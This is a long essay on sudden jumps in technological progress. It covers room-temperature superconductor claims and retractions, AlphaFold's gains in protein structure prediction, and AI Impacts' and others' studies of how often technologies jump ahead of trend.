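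The evidence for superconductivity at 298 K is fairly good but incomplete. Song and colleagues report thirteen experimental runs and zero resistance in two of the cells, and a strong magnetic field lowered the critical temperature by 11 K, as it should in a superconductor. They did not test directly for the Meissner effect, because samples 10 to 20 micrometres wide give too weak a signal. Physics World's *Ternary hydride shows signs of room-temperature superconductivity at high pressures* treats the result as a claim. Wang and colleagues, from the same university, published a theoretical explanation in January 2026, but the only experiment they cited for 298 K was their own group's. An independent laboratory still needs to repeat the experiment.

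### Claims that failed

Such records warrant caution. In 2020 Ranga Dias's group at the University of Rochester reported superconductivity at 288 K and 267 GPa in a compound of carbon, sulfur and hydrogen. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2022 after critics questioned the group's data processing. In March 2023 Dias and his colleagues reported superconductivity at 294 K in lutetium hydride containing some nitrogen, at only 1 GPa, a pressure that ordinary presses can reach. Other groups failed to reproduce the result. Eight of the paper's 11 authors asked for a retraction, citing alleged data manipulation, according to Quanta Magazine's *Room-Temperature Superconductor Discovery Meets With Resistance* (2023). *Nature* retracted the paper on 7 November, according to Science News' *Is this the superconductor of scientists’ dreams?*

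That July a Korean team had claimed superconductivity at up to 400 K, at normal pressure, in LK-99, a lead compound containing copper. If true, this would have been a far bigger step than YBCO. Laboratories and amateurs rushed to make it, and by mid-August several major laboratories had strong evidence against the claim. LK-99's resistance was much higher than copper's. The sudden drop in resistance came from an impurity, copper sulfide, which changes its crystal structure near the temperature of the drop. Some pieces partly levitated because of weak ordinary magnetism.

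LK-99 and YBCO were both cheap to make, and other laboratories needed only weeks to find out whether each claim was true. But very few laboratories can check a hydride at 260 GPa. The 2020 hydride paper was retracted only after almost two years, and a record series that included it before then would have shown progress that had not happened.

### From records to wires and magnets

A useful wire has to carry a large current, often in a strong magnetic field, and either can destroy superconductivity even far below the critical temperature. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes, who discovered superconductivity in 1911, soon hoped to build powerful magnets, but his materials stopped superconducting in weak fields. In 1961, researchers at Bell Labs showed that niobium-tin could carry large currents in a strong field. Hospitals began using superconducting magnets in MRI scanners around 1980.

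The cuprates brought new difficulties because they are brittle and consist of many small crystal grains. A misalignment of about ten degrees between neighbouring grains can cut the current they can carry roughly tenfold. Crystal defects can also weaken or suppress superconductivity in the cuprate YBCO, according to *The diffusion-driven orthorhombic to tetragonal transition in YBa2Cu3O7* (Gambino, Di Eugenio and colleagues, 2025).

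Manufacturers first packed bismuth-based cuprates into silver tubes and rolled them flat, which worked but used a lot of silver. For YBCO, they learned to grow a thin film with aligned grains on a metal ribbon. Companies began selling useful lengths of this tape around 2006, almost twenty years after the discovery. In 2021, a large magnet for a fusion machine passed its first full test. It ran at 20 K rather than 77 K because the tape carries much more current in a strong field when it is colder.

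Most MRI scanners still use niobium-titanium, an alloy with a critical temperature below 10 K. It is tough and easy to draw into wire, and buyers have preferred that to a higher critical temperature. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Smash Superconductivity Record at Normal Pressure*, expensive cooling with liquid helium is still an obstacle to wider use, nearly four decades after YBCO made it unnecessary in principle. Industry therefore had a couple of decades to prepare, even though the record temperature had jumped by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

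### The discovery came before the effort

The number of people working on high-temperature superconductors and the record critical temperature both rose steeply in 1987, but the jump in temperature mostly came first, so the added effort did not cause most of it. Two people found the first cuprate superconductor, and only a handful of groups were working on cuprates when Wu and Chu measured 93 K. Most researchers joined afterwards. Of the 110 K gained between 1974 and 1993, 70 K came before this rush and 40 K after it.

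Tokyo's confirmation and Houston's pressure experiments probably shortened the time it took to get from 35 to 93 K. But the Beijing result suggests that once several laboratories were trying variations, one of them would soon have found YBCO. More effort at that stage would have changed the date of the discovery by weeks or months, and would not have raised the compound's critical temperature.

The discovery of fission, like that of high-temperature superconductivity, came before the money and attracted it. But building a bomb after the discovery still took years of work and enormous factories, while making the cuprates took little more than the right recipe. The bomb is therefore much better evidence that concentrated effort can cause a jump. The superconductors are not a second example, because their jump led to the concentrated effort rather than resulting from it.

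Total spending on superconductors before 1986 would also have been a poor guide to how close the field was to finding high-temperature superconductors. Nearly all of it went into metals and alloys, and research on those could not have produced a cuprate. The chemists in Caen already had a closely related compound but had no reason to cool it further.

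## Protein structure prediction

In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most of the proteins in a blind test about as accurately as experiments can measure them. Four years earlier, the best predictions for the hardest proteins usually had the wrong overall shape. A small team built AlphaFold 2 after decades of public research, unlike the cuprates, which came before the rush of effort into their field.

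A protein is a chain of typically a few hundred amino acids, which are small molecules of 20 kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Myoglobin, for example, stores oxygen in muscle, and Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* describes the pocket in it that lets oxygen bind and leave again. Biologists can easily read a protein's sequence from DNA, but finding its shape by experiment is slow and expensive. It usually means growing a crystal of the protein and working out where the atoms are from how the crystal scatters X-rays. A computer can't feasibly try every shape, because even if each of 100 links could point in only three directions, there would be about 5 × 10^47 shapes.

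### CASP and its score

John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994, according to The Decoder. Every two years, laboratories give CASP the sequences of proteins whose new structures are not yet public. Research groups usually have three weeks to submit predicted structures, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors, who don't know who made each prediction, then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. CASP's proteins are harder to predict than average, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. The hardest have no detectable relative with a known structure that predictors could use as a template.

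The main score is the GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one and measure how far the central carbon atom of each amino acid is from its true position. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* gives the four cut-offs as 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the radius of an atom.)

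GDT_TS = (% within 1 Å + % within 2 Å + % within 4 Å + % within 8 Å) ÷ 4

If 40 percent of the atoms are within 1 Å, 60 percent within 2 Å, 80 percent within 4 Å and all within 8 Å, the score is 70. A random model scores between 20 and 30, according to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the report by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) on the 2018 round. A model above about 50 has the right overall fold, and one above about 75 gets many atomic details right. CASP's organisers treat scores above about 90 as competitive with experiment, because experiments have errors too.

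### From the plateau to AlphaFold

Scores rose quickly from a very low start in the first few rounds, then hardly moved on the hardest targets for about ten years. Researchers ended this plateau by looking for *coevolution* in related proteins from different species. When two amino acids touch, a change in one often requires a matching change in the other, so the two tend to vary together. Researchers can infer a lot about how the chain folds from a list of these touching pairs, or contacts.

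Researchers had tried this for a quarter of a century, but they mistook indirect links for direct ones. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also vary together, even if they don't touch. From 2014, better statistical methods that considered all pairs at once began to separate direct links from indirect ones. In 2018 several groups improved on this with deep neural networks, programs with many layers that learn from examples. These networks processed the table of contacts as an image, much as other networks processed photographs.

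The contact figures below, from the same 2019 report, are the share of the most confident predictions that were correct. The scores for 2016 and 2018 are from *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, by the blogger automatic-ally. The last score is from *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the report on the 2020 round by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021).

| Round | Correct contacts | Best score, hardest targets |
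|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | about 20% | long plateau |
| 2014 | about 25% | small gain |
| 2016 | 47% | 40 |
| 2018 | 70% | about 58 (AlphaFold) |
| 2020 | | about 85 (AlphaFold 2) |

The scores are not all defined the same way. The 2020 score uses the best model from any group for each target, and AlphaFold 2 produced that model for all but four targets. The 2018 score calculated the same way is slightly over 60.

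Contact prediction improved about as much between 2014 and 2016, without DeepMind's involvement, as it did between 2016 and 2018. In *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, Abriata and Dal Peraro call the changes of 2016 and 2018 "2 consecutive huge transformations". The first AlphaFold stood out in 2018 because it made especially good use of estimated distances between amino acids, which contain more information than yes-or-no predictions of whether two amino acids are in contact.

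### How far ahead of trend

If the best models of 1994 scored 25 on the hardest targets, the middle of the range for a random model, then the record rose by 15 points in the 22 years to 2016, or about 0.7 a year. At that rate, AlphaFold's 18-point gain would have taken 26 years rather than two.

For the short trend, automatic-ally puts AlphaFold's gain at 1.8 times the recent average, which implies an average gain of 10 points a round, or 5 a year.

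| Earlier trend | Points a year | AlphaFold (2018) | AlphaFold 2 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole series, 1994–2016 | 0.7 | 24 years ahead | 38 years ahead |
| Last few rounds before 2018 | 5 | 1.6 years ahead | 3.4 years ahead |
| 2016–2018 only | 9 | | 1 year ahead |

Both programs were jumps on the long trend by AI Impacts' ten-year standard, though not large ones. That is still true if the assumed start is 20 instead of 25, which gives figures of 18 and 28 years, or 30, which gives 38 and 57 years. Neither program was a jump on the short trend.

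The short trend is shaky too. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard researcher who made a similar comparison in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, told readers to take it with "a mountainful of salt" because it rests on three rounds. The best score also can't have been rising by ten points a round for long, since it would have been 20, no better than chance, two rounds before 2016. But even at half that pace, AlphaFold would have been about 5 years ahead of the trend and AlphaFold 2 about 9.

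A more serious problem is that the score cannot exceed 100. With a record of 58 and a trend of 5 points a year, a perfect set of predictions in 2020 would have been only 6.4 years ahead of the trend, so no result could have counted as a jump. The hyperbola fitted to the size of warships had the same defect when AI Impacts applied it to the *Great Eastern*.

AlQuraishi also extended the trend in 2018, with AlphaFold included, and thought the field might reach its goal in perhaps two more rounds, or four years; it took two years. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reports that AlphaFold 2's results surprised him by coming much sooner than he had expected. Apparently he expected slower progress than his extrapolation implied, and the extrapolation was the better forecast. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he describes the 2018 result as faster than usual but within the normal bounds of academic progress,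 and the 2020 result as very different.

### What AlphaFold 2 did differently

The first AlphaFold worked in two stages. A network estimated the distances between amino acids, and a separate procedure then bent a model chain until it fitted them. AlphaFold 2 was an entirely new design, in which a single trained system goes from the sequences to the positions of the atoms. Training could therefore adjust every part of it according to the errors in the final shape. *AlphaFold 2 is here* outlines the main steps, which are roughly as follows:

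1. The program searches databases for similar sequences from other organisms and lines them up.
2. A network builds two tables, one about the aligned sequences and one about every pair of amino acids, and repeatedly uses each to improve the other. It also checks the pairs in groups of three. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 5 Å from C, then A can't be more than 10 Å from C.
3. A second network turns the tables into positions for all the atoms.
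4. The program feeds the result back into step 2 and repeats the process, which corrects some of its mistakes.

AlphaFold 2 also estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is, so a biologist knows which parts to trust.

AlphaFold 2's success contradicted a common belief that only a simulation of the physical forces between atoms could bring rough models to atomic accuracy. CASP had added a separate category for refining such models in 2008 on that assumption. After the 2020 round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the assumption seemed to be wrong, because no refined model came close to what AlphaFold 2 produced directly.

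### Structures, sequences and computers

AlphaFold 2 was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that has collected solved structures since 1971 and held about 170,000 by 2020. By a commonly used estimate, a structure costs $100,000 on average, so replacing the archive would cost about $17 billion, six times what the United States spent on the Human Genome Project. This figure is very rough because costs vary enormously from protein to protein. Governments paid for most of the work, and biologists did nearly all of it to understand particular proteins rather than to produce training data.

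The second input was sequences. The first coevolution methods needed at least several hundred relatives of a protein, which became much easier to find after 2007, when the cost of sequencing fell sharply. Many of the new sequences came from *metagenomics*, in which researchers sequence all the DNA in a sample of soil or seawater without first identifying the organisms. According to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*, the biologist Martin Steinegger, who worked with DeepMind, suggested a metagenomic database of over two billion sequences. DeepMind's paper, reposted by HackerNoon as *AI can now predict protein shapes with near perfect accuracy*, says that prediction from related sequences had benefited greatly from the growth of both kinds of data and from deep learning.

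The third was computing. DeepMind trained the final version for a few weeks on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, which would probably have cost less than $100,000 to rent. The many trial runs before it must have cost far more, and OpenFold, an academic project to replicate AlphaFold openly, needed millions of dollars' worth of computing power.

It is unclear which of these inputs had been holding the field back. When the OpenFold researchers trained their copy of AlphaFold 2 on only 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual number, it still came close to full accuracy. The Protein Data Bank had that many chains around 2000. So the archive was probably large enough long before anyone could make full use of it, and the inputs that arrived late were the sequences, the chips and the network designs. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) reports that general-purpose AI agents still rely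 on sequence and structure databases, predicting structures reasonably well with them but much worse without them.

### The team and the field

In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (quoted by Hasnain), AlQuraishi estimated in 2018 that the academic field consisted of dozens of groups and probably low hundreds of researchers. If 200 people had worked on the problem ever since CASP began in 1994, their cumulative effort by 2020 would have been 5,200 person-years. DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 2 has 34 authors. If 25 of them worked on it full-time for two years, after a team of 10 had spent two years on the first version, DeepMind's effort would have been 70 person-years, or a little over 1 percent of the field's total.

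The model of unknown difficulty, with α at 0.3, gives such a small addition only a 0.4 percent chance of success. If the team's effort was five times as large, the chance is still only 2 percent. DeepMind may have been very lucky, but two other explanations are better. First, the model assumes that the earlier work produced only failures, when predictions were visibly improving fast by 2018. Second, person-years are a poor measure here because the team was organised differently. Two hundred academics in 40 groups average five per group, many of them students who need their own publications, and the groups compete. DeepMind put perhaps five times as many people as one such group onto a single system, including experienced engineers, and gave them far more computing power.

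AlQuraishi called the 2018 result a serious indictment of academic science. That seems harsh, given that the field had supplied the coevolution methods, the test and the data. Other groups also learned quickly. By 2020, several had surpassed the first AlphaFold, and automatic servers, some open to the public, produced results about as good as the best of 2018.

### Whether the problem was solved

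CASP's organisers described AlphaFold 2 as a solution to the classical protein folding problem, "at least for single proteins". About two thirds of the 96 targets had a model that scored above 90. Among the hardest targets, about 30 percent had a model that scored above 90, and three quarters had one that scored at least 80.

Some of the remaining errors may not have been AlphaFold 2's. The organisers examined the three targets with the worst scores. One was a flexible protein with no single shape. For another, the best predictions fitted the laboratory's raw data better than the laboratory's own structure. The third was one part of a bacterial flagellum made of 52 pieces, whose neighbours hold it in a shape it would not take alone. The groups had not been told about the neighbours. In a separate check of seven proteins, 64 of the 105 amino acids that seemed out of place were near points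 where molecules press against each other in the crystal, so the predicted shape might be more realistic inside a cell.

Crystallographers had reservations about the standard. The International Union of Crystallography's *DeepMind and CASP14* notes that a protein's structure and movements depend on whether the crystal was deep-frozen, and that the precision of a structure is a big topic. A score of 90 corresponds to an average error of about 1.5 Å, and the best crystal structures are much more precise. The word "folding" also causes confusion, because AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape without explaining how the chain gets there.

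Much of this dispute is about which problem people mean. AlphaFold 2 very nearly solved the problem of predicting the shape of a typical single protein well enough for most biologists. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that in 2024 the entrants collectively predicted the correct fold of every target. The problem is still open if it includes how proteins move and combine.

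### Complexes, RNA and moving structures

Most proteins work in *complexes*, groups of molecules bound together. The accuracy of predicted complexes rose steeply in 2022, when many research groups adapted AlphaFold 2 to predict them. In Nature's *After AlphaFold*, the biologist Yang Zhang said that everyone was using AlphaFold, and AlQuraishi warned that some of the next problems would be harder.

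In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report that progress seemed to have stalled in the 2024 round of CASP. Scores for single proteins barely changed, probably because they had reached the limits of experimental accuracy. For complexes, the score for contacts between the parts averaged around 0.8 out of 1, only slightly better than in 2022, and the 2024 targets may have been easier. Antibodies bound to their antigens were especially difficult to predict because the two partners have no shared evolutionary history to learn from. More than 30 percent of the complexes were very hard, and each group got only about a quarter of those right, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.

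Predictions were much worse for RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds into complicated shapes. Nearly all were poor unless a related structure was available, and deep learning did no better than older methods. The most likely reason is a shortage of examples, since laboratories added just 116 RNA-only structures to the Protein Data Bank in 2024. Results were also weak for molecules that switch between shapes. The assessors counted five of ten such targets as partial successes, and only one of those involved an accurate model of a state that nobody had seen before.

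For the 2026 round, CASP (2026) deliberately chose areas where deep learning had not yet succeeded. The first results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin ranked first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several existing kinds of prediction engine side by side and selects the best result. Their report comes from the winners' own side and gives only rankings, and a team can win a difficult category with mediocre predictions, so it isn't yet clear whether the plateau has ended.

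DeepMind has disbanded the AlphaFold team. Randolph (2026), in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, writes that the system had largely done what it was built to do and that outside researchers were already continuing the work.

### A change of rate that ended early

Progress in single-protein prediction is best described as an acceleration that began between 2014 and 2016. Both versions of AlphaFold appear as jumps when compared with the long-term trend, but that trend is mostly an average over a plateau that had already ended. Anyone who followed contact prediction could have seen the faster pace two years before DeepMind first competed.

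AlphaFold 2 still came years earlier than the previous pace of progress would suggest. The second-placed team of 2018 had improved at about the average recent pace, which would put its score at about 50. At 5 points a year, a field without DeepMind would have reached 85 in 2025 instead of 2020. At half that pace, it would have taken until 2032. The gap may have been smaller, because progress was speeding up. In 2021 academics at the University of Washington came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy before DeepMind had published the details. But they had seen the results and a rough outline of the method, and knowing that a problem can be solved is a great help, as it was for the Soviet atomic bomb project after Hiroshima.

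The build-up of data explains why such a small team could do this, but not why it happened in 2020. The archive of structures grew steadily for half a century, and for much of that time the scores barely moved, so nobody could have told from its size alone when prediction would start to work. Because few RNA structures have been solved, the same methods may not succeed for RNA soon, however many people work on them.

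## What larger samples of technologies show

Two of the six fields, explosives and superconductors, had a jump of more than a century. Six hand-picked fields can't show how common such jumps are, but several groups have studied larger collections of technologies. In AI Impacts' collection, Grace counts ten events that caused robust jumps of at least 100 years and five that caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 events beat the expected level by ten years or more, but the earlier trends were too unclear for her to call those jumps robust.

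Twelve of the trends had a large robust jump. Grace gives the total number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another, but 12 is 32 percent of either number. On average, large robust jumps account for 14 percent of all the progress in a trend, or 38 percent in the trends that had at least one. AI Impacts also calculates a rate of about one large robust jump per thousand years of a trend.

These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 trends had ever jumped, and people suggested half of those 50 but only 5 percent of the rest. The collection would then contain 25 trends with a jump and about 48 without, so a true share of 5 percent would look like 34 percent. AI Impacts may also have missed some jumps because it studied some trends for only part of their history, but this error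 in the other direction is smaller.

### The ten large jumps

The sizes below are AI Impacts' estimates.

| Event | Metric | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
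| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBCO, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

Six of the ten were single costly projects: the pyramid, the ship, the two cables, the gun and the bridge. In most of these cases, hardly anyone had spent much on the feature before. The height of the tallest known structure had risen from 5 to 13 metres over seven thousand years when the Egyptians built the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser. Four more record pyramids followed within about a century, the last 146.5 metres tall, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The *Great Eastern* was meant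 to carry passengers to the Far East, but there were never enough passengers. The Paris Gun had a small payload and could reliably hit only something as big as a city.

Korzekwa, who worked on AI Impacts' collection, later wrote that many of the records for buildings and ships seem to have happened mainly because somebody wanted a very large one and could pay for it. The materials and methods already existed. Forecasters could not have predicted the date of such a record from the technology alone, and would have underestimated what was possible if they had looked only at past records.

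The George Washington Bridge fits this description less well. Many people wanted long bridges, and this one connects New York City with New Jersey, a route so useful that the bridge later became the busiest road bridge in the world. It also relied on a new theory that the weight of a long deck helps keep it steady. The deck could therefore be very thin. Its length was about 350 times its thickness, compared with about 60 times for most long suspension bridges of the period.

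The other four had little in common financially. The bomb and the missile came from enormous state programmes, Alcock and Brown flew a modified bomber to win a newspaper's prize, and YBCO cost almost nothing to make.

### Crossing the Atlantic

Four of the ten large jumps involve the speed of crossing the Atlantic. A vehicle or cable counts on this metric only if it gets all the way across, so range is a threshold. The next table gives AI Impacts' series for the speed of carrying a military payload across, from the age of steamships onwards.

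| Year | Carrier | Speed in knots | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1884 | The liner *Oregon* | 18.6 | 10 |
| 1919 | Alcock and Brown's bomber | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 |
| 1957 | R-7 missile | about 10,000 | about 500 |

The two big jumps came when a new kind of vehicle first had enough range to make the crossing. Between those jumps, aircraft that could already make it got faster in much smaller steps.

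AI Impacts' figure of 351 years for the 1919 jump implies that ocean liners were gaining about 0.22 knots a year. If aircraft speed grew by a constant 9 percent a year, from the 26 knots of the Wright brothers' aircraft in 1903 to 106 knots in 1919, the size of the jump would depend on when aircraft first had the range to cross the Atlantic.

| First crossing | Aircraft speed in knots | Jump in years |
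|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 26 | 6 |
| 1909 | 44 | about 80 |
| 1914 | 68 | about 190 |
| 1919 | 106 | 351 |

Each year before the first crossing made the jump larger, although aircraft were improving steadily. (Even the 6-year figure is generous because, as Grace points out, it compares the Wright brothers' top speed with a liner's average over a whole voyage.) More money for long-range aircraft before the war might therefore have led to an earlier crossing and a smaller jump. With this kind of threshold, concentrated effort can make a jump smaller because the new technology has less time to pull ahead of the old one unnoticed.

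For the missile, range and speed are directly connected. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it has to be fast to go far. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the slowest launch that can cover a distance *d* gives an average speed over the ground of

average speed = √(g × d ÷ 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a crossing of 1,600 miles, this comes to about 3,550 metres a second, or 6,900 knots, which is 24 times the speed of the Constellation. Grace gets about 7,000 knots and notes that even this speed would have been a jump of hundreds of years. The R-7 was faster still. It cut the time for a payload to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

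A jump was likely because rockets were improving faster than aircraft. It was not inevitable, since aircraft might have become that fast before anyone built a long-range rocket.

The telegraph already carried messages between cities on land very fast, so the Atlantic cable needed length more than speed. In 1865 the *Great Eastern* laid 1,062 miles of it before the cable snapped and the end sank. The unfinished cable couldn't carry messages, so the speed record didn't change. The following year's attempt succeeded. The eight years between the two working cables were mostly due to a lack of support, and Grace suspects that one persistent businessman, Cyrus Field, brought the result forward by years. He led all five attempts, put in his own money and repeatedly found new investors. Like the money for the Manhattan Project, his persistence affected the date much more than the size of the jump.

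Once there were cables across the Atlantic, people cared about how much they could carry. AI Impacts found no jump in the cables' total capacity between 1956 and 2018 that equalled ten or more years of progress at the previous rate.

### Where jumps are most common

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by type. A *feature* is a useful characteristic that isn't the main purpose of the work, such as the size of a ship. A *performance measure* comes close to that purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. It also separated products from technical quantities, such as the brightness of a light source.

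| Type of metric | Trends | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps per trend | Trends with a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 |

These counts include jumps that were not robust. Product features had by far the most jumps, which fits the idea that progress is smoother when many people work directly on what a metric measures. If many customers want cheaper cotton, manufacturers have probably already made most of the improvements worth paying for. Few people need the tallest building in the world, so the record can stay well below what is possible until somebody decides to beat it.

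The evidence for this is weaker than 73 jumps might suggest. Four of the trends are different versions of the record for the tallest structure, and each had between five and eight jumps. Two more are the tonnage and displacement of British warships, which had eleven and six. These six trends cover only two subjects but account for at least half of the jumps in product features. The warship jumps also disappear if the trend is treated as a hyperbola. People may also notice jumps in products more easily than in other things, which would make the product trends they suggested more likely to contain one.

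An invention's fame is also a poor guide to whether it brought sudden progress. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used it widely. It was much less unpleasant than the previous drug, but it seems to have been little more effective among patients who took their treatment. AI Impacts also found no jumps in the performance of particle accelerators.

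Jumps often coincided with changes in the rate of progress. Of the 38 trends, 15 had at least one sharp change of rate, and in 14 of those a sharp change came at the same time as a jump. The British Fairey Delta 2 broke the airspeed record in 1956, 19 years ahead of the trend, and the record's average growth rose from 16 to 129 miles an hour per year. The brightest artificial light improved by about half a percent a year before a jump in 1943 and by an average of 90 percent a year over the next 65 years, mostly because of lasers. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking, and widely spaced records may explain part of it.

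A jump can also be followed by a long period without progress, as happened after the last great pyramid. Progress seems more likely to speed up after a jump that comes from a new method others can improve than after one that comes from a very large example of an old method.

### Fifty technologies from a list

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting with a list compiled without jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, read briefly about each and judged whether its progress had been abrupt. He decided that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which means that 24 percent of the technologies had a big jump.

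Sempere used a looser test for jumps than AI Impacts did. He counted radar because its whole development was so fast, although engineers improved it in several stages during the Second World War. He also counted the printing press, for which AI Impacts found no robust jump. He guessed that a third of his 12 big jumps would pass AI Impacts' test, which would be 4 technologies in 50, or 8 percent.

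AI Impacts had already studied eight of Sempere's 50 technologies. Sempere thought seven of the eight had plausibly made a big jump, and AI Impacts had found a large, robust jump in three of those seven. If the same proportion of his 12 big jumps met AI Impacts' standard, that would be about 5 technologies in 50. The overlap is far too small to establish the figure, but around one in ten seems more believable for technology in general than AI Impacts' 32 percent.

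Sempere estimated that a technology that has a jump at some point has about a 1 percent chance of one in any given year. Since about one in ten technologies has a jump, the chance for a technology chosen at random is about 0.1 percent a year. The estimate relies on one person's reading of encyclopaedia articles, and the list includes only fairly successful technologies.

### How useful the first version is

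In his later work on major advances, Korzekwa noticed that the first version of a new technology is usually almost useless. Alcock and Brown barely made it across the Atlantic, and the first transatlantic cable soon broke down. Engineers trying to reach a milestone focus on what it requires and neglect the rest. Someone converting a bomber to cross the ocean, for example, gives up its ability to carry bombs. According to Korzekwa, Theodore Maiman won the race to build the first laser partly because his competitors were trying to build more practical ones.

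This gives people some time to prepare even when a record jumps, as they had with superconducting wire. But Korzekwa also found that progress often speeds up after a major advance, so that time can be short. The first nuclear weapons yielded around 25 kilotons at most, and less than ten years later the United States had bombs a thousand times as powerful and nuclear artillery shells. Nuclear weapons are also his main exception to the rule that first versions are useless. Because fissile material was so scarce and the war so urgent, the Manhattan Project solved many practical problems before its first test.

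Korzekwa did not check these patterns systematically, and he took most of his examples from technologies that people had suggested as possible jumps. Moore's law is a clear counterexample to the pattern of faster progress after each advance, since chips improved at a steady pace through several changes of technology.

### Steps in finer data

In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, the marketing researchers Sood and Tellis (2005) followed 14 technologies in four markets. They found long periods without improvement, followed by sharp steps, which seems to conflict with the rarity of large jumps. Some rival technologies overtook each other several times and others never did. These findings contradicted what many people in business had believed, which was that a technology's performance rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again in an S-shaped curve, and that a new technology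 overtakes an old one once.

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) presents a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which predicts how long a technology will stay at its present level and how far it will then rise. The researchers compared it with eight other models on 25 technologies in six markets, using a total of 804 years of data, and report that it predicted better than smooth curves such as Moore's law.

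The researchers also found that steps became smaller and waits longer as more technologies competed in a market. They had considered in advance that competition might either encourage breakthroughs or spread limited money and talent across too many approaches. The result fits the second explanation, and suggests that the effect of extra effort depends partly on whether it goes into one approach or several. Technologies that had already improved many times tended to take smaller and more frequent steps.

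M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, looked for steps in 1,739,040 product records from the catalogues of two electronic component distributors. For each capability, such as the clock speed of a memory chip, they took the level that only the best 1 percent of a year's products reached. The *frontier* is the highest such level so far. They counted a rise in the frontier of more than about 26 percent as a substantial advance.

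Among 29 hand-picked capabilities, 49 of 63 episodes of substantial advance, or 77.8 percent, lasted only one year. Over the three years starting with an advance, the first year contributed 79.3 percent of the total gain on average, measured in logarithms. Most products were far behind the frontier, and in a typical capability only about 1.5 percent of the records reached at least three quarters of the frontier level.

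Short episodes may be common simply because substantial advances are infrequent. In a wider sample of 204 capabilities, M'Hamdi and Jeong recorded 270 advances in 2,449 yearly observations, or about 11 percent. If advances came at random with an 11 percent chance each year, 89 percent of episodes would last only one year, since few advances would be followed by another the next year. The two samples differ, so this figure is only roughly comparable with the 77.8 percent. M'Hamdi and Jeong say they still need to compare their results with models of smooth progress and of rare events. They also warn that missing years in the catalogues can make several improvements look like one.

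They then tried to predict the advances. Their basic model used four facts about a capability's past, and a larger one added 20 facts about the market, including how many manufacturers were competing. The larger model did worse in 15 of the 19 years they tested. When it gave an advance a 30 to 40 percent chance, one happened only 10 percent of the time. The catalogues contain no sales figures, prices or research budgets, so the larger model's poor results don't show that demand or effort is useless for prediction.

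### Records counted by attempts

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, measured time in attempts instead of years. They collected about 6.8 million solutions to 6,700 tasks in nine datasets. The datasets include ones on superconductors, protein structures, AI programs, Formula 1 lap speeds and laboratory experiments in which people took turns to improve a wheel. Data science contests on the website Kaggle supplied 85 percent of the solutions. Each task has a score, so Yin and Wang could identify every attempt that beat all the earlier ones.

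They found three patterns in all nine datasets:

- Most attempts fall within a few long periods without a record, and most records come in short bursts.
- The number of records grows more slowly than the number of attempts, but faster than it would if every attempt were an independent random draw.
- The longer a task has gone without a record, the longer it will probably wait for the next one.

If each attempt were an independent draw from the same set of possible results, the *n*th attempt would have a 1 in *n* chance of being the best so far. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts would add only about 2.3 records on average. If each attempt instead had the same fixed chance of beating the record, ten times as many attempts would produce ten times as many records.

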